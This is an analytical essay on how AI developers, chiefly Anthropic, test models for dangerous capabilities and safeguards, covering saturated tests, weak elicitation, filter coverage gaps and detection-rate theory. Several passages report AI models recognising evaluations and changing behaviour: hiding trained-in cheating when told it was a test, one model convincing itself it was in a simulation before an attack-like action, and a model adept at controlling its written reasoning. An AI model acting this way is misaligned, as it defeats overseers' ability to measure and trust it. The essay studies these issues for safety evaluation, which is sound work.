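Anthropic now uses the overall pace of progress in a similar way. If capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI can't be causing an acceleration. If they are, someone has to find out why. Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, so the company investigated and concluded that the gains came from factors other than AI speeding up its research.

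That escalation left Anthropic relying on less objective evidence, namely noisy trends and staff members' opinions of the model, which it describes as inherently subjective. Mougan and colleagues assume that evaluators can move from a simple test to a more realistic one, but this works only if a better test exists.

### Models that a developer already treats as over the threshold

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview was mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the company's mark of 0.80. It scored 0.574 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. In a separate trial, PhD biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors that would each have guaranteed failure, but Anthropic would have considered only an average below 1.8 notable.

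Anthropic applied its filters and access controls without resolving the conflict. According to the system card, when the necessary safeguards are in place, the company may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk".

Anthropic had already done something similar for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A crossing would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so less depended on that judgment.

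This is a sensible way to save effort, as long as the safeguards are adequate for a model over the threshold. Capability tests are still useful because a developer needs to know if a model is approaching the next threshold, where the present safeguards may be too narrow. Capability also determines how much harm could follow if the safeguards fail.

For example, Anthropic ran the protocol trial with 12 people using Mythos Preview. The trial had little value for deciding whether to apply the filters, because Anthropic was going to apply them anyway. But people using Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than those using Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6, which suggests that a failure of the filters would be more serious with the newer model.

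### Testing whether the safeguards work

Once a developer relies on its safeguards, testing them can be worth much more than testing the model again. In the release example, the capability test was worth nothing at a prior of 50%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguards have an unnoticed fault that would let a dangerous model do 50 units of extra harm. The fault adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5 units to the expected loss. A check that finds 80% of such faults in time to prevent the harm is worth 2 units, minus the cost of the check and the repairs.

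Anthropic disclosed a real fault of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company pays outside contractors to chat with its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological filters did not run on any traffic from these human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers the filters were meant to block.

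The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic later used one of its models to search every human message from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

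Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But its February Risk Report had not considered the feedback platforms, and the company has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also says that other, similar gaps are now more likely to exist. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that such gaps are the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had found an unfiltered route rather than a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a filtered model to answer anyway).

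To find this gap, Anthropic needed a coverage check, in which someone lists every route to the model, tests each one with a message that the filters should block, and confirms that they block it and log it. More capability testing would not have found the gap, and neither would attacks on the filters through the public service, where the filters were running. A coverage check would probably cost far less than an uplift trial, and the response to a bad result is obvious.

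The gap also shows the risk of analyzing thresholds less once safeguards are in place. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card described Anthropic's protections as sufficient to keep the risk from known weapons very low, but for most of the preceding year the filters had not been running for tens of thousands of people. A developer that does less capability testing because it trusts its safeguards should put some of the freed effort into checking that they work.

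Anthropic has put more effort into testing how well the filters resist attack. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system for attacking its biological filters. The company compared the system with people who had competed for rewards by attacking the same filters between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. At that speed, a developer could test its filters before release even without time for an uplift trial.

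Outside testers may still find weaknesses that a company misses. Thezvi concluded from the August Risk Report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. The report covered events only up to July, so it doesn't show how AISI compares with the finished automated system.

Safeguard tests also have to measure how often filters block legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained the filter for Fable 5, one of its public models, to allow more harmless biology questions. Anthropic then checked that the new version would still generally block harmful content and dual-use research. The results of such a check help a developer decide whether to replace the old filter.

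### Choosing test cases within a benchmark

After choosing a model and a domain, an evaluator must also decide which tasks to run and how often to repeat them. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied this problem with an AI agent that handles airline bookings. The agent's behavior can vary between runs of the same task, so evaluators need to run each task several times. Most benchmarks repeat every task equally often, even though some tasks never go wrong and some mistakes matter much more than others.

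Their method gives each task a fixed impact score for how much a failure would matter, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. The evaluator also keeps a probability distribution for each task's failure rate. It begins as Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and then narrows as results come in. Before each run, the evaluator draws a random failure rate θ from each task's distribution and calculates:

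priority = impact score × θ

The task with the highest priority runs next. This technique is called Thompson sampling. Tasks with few results have wide distributions, so the rate drawn for them is sometimes high enough that they run next. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also fit a model that predicts failure from a task's features, such as whether it involves a payment, so the evaluator has some guidance about tasks it hasn't tried.

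The method was tested by replaying 824 recorded runs of 70 tasks. Each failure earned points equal to its impact score, and the method's total was compared with the highest total possible for someone who knew the results in advance.

| Method | Share of the maximum after 50 runs | After 300 runs | After 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Mostly the highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
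| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the full method found about 3.5 times as many impact-weighted failures as equal repetition, and five times as many per dollar, counting only the cost of the simulated customer and not the agent. It used 2.8% of its runs on tasks that never failed in the recorded data, compared with 34.2% for equal repetition. But a much simpler rule, which usually picks the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, got most of the benefit.

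These savings are in finding failures, which is different from improving a decision. The score gives full credit for repeated failures on the same task, so the method can score well by rerunning a task the evaluator already knows is unreliable. For a developer deciding whether to release the agent, a tenth failure on one payment task is probably less useful than a first failure on another. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

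Choosing among risk domains is like choosing among airline tasks in that the budget is limited, the stakes differ and early results can guide later tests. But an evaluator can run 50 airline tasks quickly and adjust after each one, while a few large biology or cyber trials can use up a year's budget before producing much to learn from. Risk domains also lack the airline tasks' known correct answers and simple, shared impact scale. Even a good trial may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

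The method could be more useful for testing safeguards, where an evaluator can send thousands of quick attacks through many routes and immediately see which ones get through. Concentrating on known weak points can still leave other weak points untested, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that evaluators should treat a rarely tested task as unexamined rather than safe.

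## Why some test results cannot settle whether a threshold is crossed

Testing a model near a threshold is useful only if dangerous and safe models tend to get different results. How well a test separates them depends on its catch rate, the share of dangerous models it flags, and its clearance rate, the share of safe models it clears. In the release example, these were 80% and 90%. A test that flagged 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones would have no value, whatever the prior, because its result would leave the probability of danger unchanged.

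Some faults lower the catch rate and others lower the clearance rate. The table compares the test from the release example with two faulty versions.

| Test | Catch rate | Clearance rate | Priors at which it is useful | Value at a prior of 5% | Value at a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 1.1% to 28.6% | 2.84 | 2.2 |
| Too easy | 98% | 20% | 6.8% to 47.1% | 0 | 0.9 |
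| Fails to draw out the model's ability | 40% | 95% | 1.1% to 12.3% | 1.4 | 0 |

The test that is too easy flags most safe models, so a flag is weak evidence of danger. At a prior of 5%, a flag raises the probability of danger only to 6.1%, which is below the break-even point of 8.2%, so the developer leaves the safeguards off whatever the result. With the test that fails to draw out the model's ability, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. At a prior of 20%, it lowers the probability of danger only to 13.6%, still above break-even, so the developer keeps the safeguards on whatever the result.

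These values assume that the developer knows the true rates. Suppose it runs the test in the last row but believes that the original's rates apply. At a prior of 20%, it would conclude from a clean result that the chance of danger was 5.3%, and it would leave the safeguards off. Its expected loss would be 13.1, compared with 8.4 if it had run no test and used the safeguards.

### Saturation and the "zone of ambiguity"

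A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. The catch rate stays high, but the clearance rate falls because both safe and dangerous models pass.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), for example, even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic keeps under its weaker safeguards, scored 39.7% on the virology questions with images, well above the experts' average of 22.1%. All the models now beat the experts, so Anthropic reports this score only to track the trend.

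Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, was tested on whether it could run an influence campaign. A version without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

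Even a controlled trial can fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one that Anthropic ran on earlier models, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. This was within Opus 4's range of 50% to 76%, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 had crossed it. The trial did show that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, since its users scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points.

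The other evidence on Opus 4 was also mixed. Deloitte's experts thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but every trial participant who used it made critical errors. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards and left Sonnet 4 under the weaker ones.

### Vague thresholds

An accurate measurement can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold if people disagree about where the threshold is. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in 2026. A model now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons.

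For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for evidence of this in an exercise on crop protection. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one plant disease team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

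Someone could reasonably conclude from this that the model had substituted for the missing specialists. Anthropic interpreted it to mean that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, but that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details the model had missed. Given its other evidence as well, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

Five teams are too few to measure a small difference, and no team worked without the model. But even a much larger exercise would not settle the disagreement unless someone first decided how small the specialists' advantage must be for the model to count as a substitute for them.

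A developer that reads a vague threshold strictly will flag more safe models, and one that reads it leniently will clear more dangerous ones. Thezvi no longer takes the wording of such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to get around the rule when a technical crossing seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously risky but technically falls short. If he is right, the developer's general impression of a model matters more than the model's exact score.

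### Weak elicitation and small expert panels

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more computing power. Too little elicitation lowers the catch rate, because a dangerous model can look incapable.

Refusals can also prevent a test from settling whether a threshold is crossed. They lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in several biological tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier version trained without the usual refusals. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

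Weak elicitation is harder to notice than saturation. Evaluators can see when scores are near the maximum, but a low score caused by weak elicitation looks the same as one caused by a lack of ability.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but found weaknesses in the evidence. In one automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences, the instructions limited human participants to two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which cost about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the model's limit, show how its score changes with more computing, or justify the present allowance.

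At the same price, an attempt with ten million tokens would cost about $500, far less than an uplift trial. If the score levelled off, the test would be better evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the score kept rising, Anthropic would know that it had underestimated the model.

The reviewers also thought the judgment depended too much on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the relevant exercises, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it a 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

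Random error in a small panel's scores can cause both missed crossings and false alarms. But if a developer is reassured because nobody gave the top score, the greater danger is a missed crossing. Suppose one expert in five would give the top score to a model that had crossed the threshold. The chance that nobody would give it is 51% with a panel of three and 11% with a panel of ten.

The reviewers said Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since at least May 28, 2026. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks, although outside groups had examined the model for other dangers. The lack of a new test may matter less for now, because the reviewers did not think the RNA test was saturated. A larger computing allowance and more experts would be quicker improvements.

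### Models that suspect they are being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. Either would lower the catch rate. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted by the unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

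Random suspicion would do limited harm to the tests, since the other 71% of transcripts would still show the model's usual behavior. The harm would be greater if models were most suspicious in the scenarios that most tempted them to misbehave, which may also be the most contrived.

An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can hide a trait. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. On the ImpossibleCode coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the exercise as a test for cheating. In its written reasoning, it often explained that it was holding back because that was the desired behavior in the test. The same instructions made no significant difference to the model before this training. Presenting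 the exercise as a test therefore hid cheating in the model that evaluators would most want to catch.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's explanation of an incident involving Mythos 5. The model correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". In a simulation, similar reasoning could cause a model to fail a behavioral test it would normally pass, which would lower the clearance rate. But a model that mistakes the real world for a test can cause harm.

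Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of deliberate underperformance. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of detected cases slightly less reassuring.

### The judgment on automated AI research

Several of these faults affected Anthropic's February 2026 judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal test suite. On another, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but that cutoff was based on the suite designer's judgment.

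With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had more than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

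METR (2026) reviewed this part of the Risk Report and concluded that the evidence was inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

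METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and wrote an updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which keeps these other criticisms:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", so their answers were consistent with any risk from 0% to 50%.
- The introduction said that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". This may have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.
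- METR's earlier experiments on software developers made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.
- Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that it had pressured them strongly, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

All four problems could lower the catch rate. The answer options alone would keep the survey from settling a decision like the one in the release example, where the developer needs to know whether the probability of danger is below 8.2%. The selective follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody checked whether the other 11 people had also misunderstood the question. A larger survey would reduce random error but not these biases.

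METR also argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still accelerate dramatically if people chose the direction of research and models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR accepted the low-risk conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR says it made no redactions.

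By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, and it was less confident in the new rating. The reason it gave when assessing Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, was that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

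### Precaution, harder tests or other evidence

A developer with an ambiguous result can apply safeguards as a precaution, build a harder test, or argue from other evidence. It should first make easy fixes to its existing tests. Adding a "<1% chance" option to the staff survey, as METR suggested, would take almost no effort, and neither that nor a larger token allowance requires a new test.

Precaution is the better choice when adequate safeguards already exist and are less of a burden than continued uncertainty. At a prior of 20%, the developer in the release example expects to lose 8.4 with the safeguards on, and even the original test would reduce that by only 2.2. In biology, Anthropic says that it could apply its stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost. It also kept expanded biology restrictions on the public version of Mythos 5.1, despite judging that the model had not crossed the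 novel-weapons threshold. A mistake in that judgment would therefore do less harm, though it could still affect decisions about the vetted scientists who get a less restricted version.

Adding safeguards without first settling whether a threshold is crossed works much better when a test is saturated than when elicitation is weak or the model suspects it is being tested. A high score on a saturated test can prompt a developer to add safeguards, but a falsely low score gives it no reason to. A developer that suspects its scores are too low should next put effort into better elicitation or more realistic tests.

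Precaution also does little to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic found that it had only a weak case to offer them while it was uncertain itself. The safeguards needed at higher levels of capability may not exist either. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

A harder test becomes more valuable when precaution is expensive or unavailable. For example, Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A test that quickly resolves such doubt could save much of the cost of delaying a product.

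The value of a new test also depends on how long it will last. Suppose a test costs 6 units to build and saves 2.2 units each time the developer uses it on a model with a prior of 20%. Ignoring running costs, the savings exceed the building cost after three models. If the test becomes saturated after two, the developer would have done better to use the safeguards.

Anthropic's CoBench, a harder test of AI research ability, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

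CoBench can still measure improvement, but two more gains as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take a model past the mark. Staff also identified choosing what to work on and managing a vague project as weaknesses of Opus 4.6, and these skills differ from diagnosing known problems. A developer replacing a saturated test should include the abilities that still separate models from researchers, or the new test may become saturated before it can show whether the threshold has been crossed.

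Other evidence is the better use of effort when it already exists, or when a developer can collect it easily and its errors are unrelated to those of the tests. The public record on Opus 4.6 met these conditions, but it accumulated after release, too late to inform the original decision. For earlier warnings, METR recommends tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency and the amount spent on various inputs to AI research.

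Some measures can show that something has changed without showing whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in daily lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026. The company takes this as a sign of acceleration but says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its threshold for AI research is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and a count of lines of code can't confirm that.

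Different measures can also give conflicting results. Model 2 had a large lead on CoBench but was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's overall capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the capability of a model built for internal work. Anthropic could check this by comparing Model 2 and Mythos 5 on a sample of current research tasks and having staff grade the results blind. That would probably be more useful than adding another general indicator, because it would test his explanation.

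## How narrow testing misses a crossed threshold

A developer with good tests can still miss a crossed threshold if the tests cover too little of the range of ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical theory of how this happens.

### The theory

The theory puts danger on a single scale. Nobody can observe an AI model's true level, y_t, which rises over time as models improve. Evaluators have tests for different levels. A model always fails tests above its true level and, because tests are imperfect, passes only some of those below it. The detection rate r(y) describes how well evaluators test at level y. In a narrow band of width dy around y, a model whose true level is above this band has probability r(y)dy of passing a test.

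The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the model passes. The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level y is:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The estimate can be that low only if the model fails every test between y and its true level. The chance of failing in each narrow band is 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying these chances across all the bands gives the exponential.

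Bova and colleagues judge a testing programme by three measures:

- Bias is the average estimate minus the true level, E[ŷ | y_t] − y_t. It is never above zero, because the theory has no false alarms. If the detection rate is a constant k, the bias settles at −1/k.
- Detection probability is the chance that the estimate has reached a threshold y\*, which is 1 − F(y\*). It depends only on the testing between the threshold and the model's true level.
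- Lag is the average time between the crossing and its detection, counting only crossings that someone detects.

### When testing thins out above the threshold

In the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the true level rises by 1 at each time step. A strong testing programme has four times the detection rate of a weak one, and rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce the published results. In the second and third rows below, both rates drop to 0.1 above level 6, as they might if evaluators had no resources to build harder tests.

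| Testing | Strong: crossing never noticed | Strong: lag in steps | Weak: crossing never noticed | Weak: lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale | Almost 0% | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Almost none above 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 41% | 1.27 |
| Almost none above 6, threshold moved to 8 | 82% | About 1 | 82% | About 1 |

The 41% comes from integrating the weak programme's rate from level 5 to level 10. The rate is 0.5 from level 5 to 6, which adds 0.5, and 0.1 over the four levels from 6 to 10, which adds 0.4. The integral is therefore 0.9, and the chance of failing every test above the threshold is e^(−0.9), or 41%. With even testing, the rate is 0.5 over all five levels, so the integral is 2.5 and the chance is e^(−2.5), or 8%.

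When the threshold is at 8, the strong programme is no better than the weak one, since both have the same rate above level 6. The strong programme's extra testing is all at level 6 or below, where it can't reveal the crossing.

The weak programme's lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when its testing gets worse, because the lag counts only detected crossings and many that were detected late are now missed. An evaluator that reviewed only the crossings it had caught could conclude that its programme had improved.

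Narrow testing also puts the estimates further below the true level. When the true level is 10, testing spread evenly across levels gives average estimates of about 9.5 for the strong programme and 8 for the weak one. With almost no testing above level 6, the averages are about 6.4 and 5.4.

This affects how much a programme is worth. For the developer in the release example with a prior of 20%, suppose a dangerous model would be at level 10. With almost no testing above level 6, the strong programme would still be worth about 4.8 units, given that it raises no false alarms. The weak programme would be worth nothing, because its 41% chance of missing the danger is high enough that the developer would use the safeguards even after a clean result.

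### Dividing a fixed amount of testing

Suppose an evaluator has the same total amount of testing as the weak programme, which is 5 units (a rate of 0.5 over ten levels). If a unit takes the same effort at every level, the evaluator can move units anywhere along the scale. The threshold is again at level 5.

| Where the 5 units go | Average estimate when the true level is 4 | Crossing noticed within one step | Crossing never noticed by level 10 | Average estimate when the true level is 9 |
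|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | 2.3 | 39% | 8% | 7.0 |
| All from 0 to 5 | 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| All from 5 to 6 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 5.8 |
| All from 6 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 8.1 |
| 2 below 5, 2 from 5 to 6, 1 above 6 | 2.0 | 86% | 5% | 6.5 |

Tests just above the threshold matter most for noticing a crossing promptly, because they are the first a model can pass after crossing. Without tests below the threshold, a developer gets no warning that a model is approaching it and may have no safeguards ready. The hardest tests matter most after a sudden jump. If a model goes from level 4 to level 9 in one release and the developer only has tests between levels 5 and 6, those tests will almost certainly reveal the crossing, but the developer will think the model is barely over the threshold.

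Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide each period's budget between the current frontier and more severe levels. An evaluator who tests only near the frontier has to guess from past estimates where the next model will be. Those estimates are too low, so the next tests are too easy and the bias grows. An evaluator who tests only at a distant threshold sees no upward trend and may cut the testing budget as a result. Starting late also leaves the evaluator with less time to build the same tests and less idea of where to aim them.

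Harder tests usually cost more. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's data on software tasks to estimate that the cost of running a task doubles when the time a person would need for it doubles. The hardest tasks, those that would take a person at least half as long as the longest one, therefore account for about half the cost of a broad set, which makes them the obvious ones to cut.

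Bova simulated such cuts in evaluations run every three months from 2025 to 2030, with a threshold at tasks that take a person about two weeks. A full evaluation included tasks on which the model had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success. When the budget was too small, the evaluator dropped the hardest tasks first. Bova compared two ways of estimating capability from the results. One adds up success rates, weighting harder tasks more. With reduced budgets, it detected the crossing late, and often not at all, because dropping hard tasks lowers the highest score a model can get. The other method, which fits a curve relating success to task difficulty and can extend it beyond the hardest task in the test, had no such lag.

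This improvement takes little effort for any evaluator who knows how difficult each task is. But the simulated models succeeded and failed according to the same kind of curve that the second method fits, so the simulation was bound to favour that method. Real models could do well on day-long tasks and then fail at two-week ones for reasons that shorter tasks don't reveal, so evaluators should still keep a few of the hardest tasks to check the curve.

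Real testing has sometimes had the weakness described in the theory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) noted that many evaluations tested for levels of risk far below catastrophic. Its example was OpenAI's illustrative tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which were designed to show whether a model was still in the "low" risk category.

Anthropic's models may have crossed its threshold for AI research before the company noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster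 progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's most concrete tests were saturated, so it had few ways to notice a crossing from test scores alone.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The single scale is the easiest assumption to attack. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that existing measures can rank AI models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a one-point gain need not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. If so, a lag of "1.5 steps" or a bias of "two levels" has no fixed meaning. This objection doesn't affect the chance of missing a crossing, which depends on the total amount of detection between the threshold and the model's true level. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change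 that total, as long as the tests stay in the same order.

The problem is worse if the tests have no single order. Epoch AI found that progress on several of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but a measure based on the coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. Without a single order, evaluators need a separate calculation for each kind of ability, with tests on both sides of each threshold. Even that could miss a model that is dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities, a possibility that Bova and colleagues raise.

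False alarms are a bigger problem for this theory than for most, because the estimate is the highest level detected. Suppose a safe model takes 20 tests above the threshold, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 33%, and one is enough to put the estimate over the threshold. Adding severe tests therefore isn't always an improvement, and a developer facing expensive safeguards might want a second test to confirm the first. But a programme with no tests above the threshold still can't detect a real crossing.

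Bova and colleagues also assume that if a model fails a test it was able to pass, later models fail it too, so only newly passable tests provide information. They describe an alternative in which evaluators rerun all the old tests at each step and every new model has a fresh chance of passing them. This reduces the weak programme's chance of missing the crossing from 41% to 3%, but only from 82% to 74% when the threshold is at 8. Rerunning tests can make up for weak testing near the threshold, but it does little where there are almost no tests to rerun. It also won't help if the original failure had a lasting cause, such as a task that measures the wrong skill.

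The theory assumes that failing one test does not change the chance of passing another, which makes large testing programmes look safer than they are. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much elicitation can matter. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Inadequate supporting software could affect every test that uses it.

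Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that such a fault cuts all of the strong programme's detection rates to a quarter. With almost no testing above 6, the programme's chance of missing the crossing then rises from 9% to 18%. More tests of the same kind would share the fault, so the evaluator would probably gain more from a different method, such as expert probing or a separate team with its own tools.

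The detection rates are also hard to measure. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that they could not yet convert the results into detection rates. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi address part of this problem by asking how many failures justify a claim that a model can't do something. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 independent attempts without a success. Checking the results as they arrive can cut the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the ability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found that several widely cited negative results came from too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

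### Spacing tests and forecasting jumps

Evaluators can't test continuously, so they have to decide how far a model may advance between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual answer, a safety buffer. The developer sets an alert short of the threshold and measures the gap in months or in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Google's framework for relying on a buffer without explaining what the buffer was or how it determined the frequency of tests.

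A buffer works only if a weaker ability appears before the dangerous one and leaves enough time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the time between the two may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both may appear together. More frequent testing helps in the first case, but in the second, only tests of the dangerous ability itself can reveal it.

A buffer measured in months also shrinks when progress speeds up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, in 13 OpenAI models. Since early 2026 this loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. If danger tracked this loss, a developer that used to test every six months would now have to test about every 26 days to keep the same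 amount of progress between tests.

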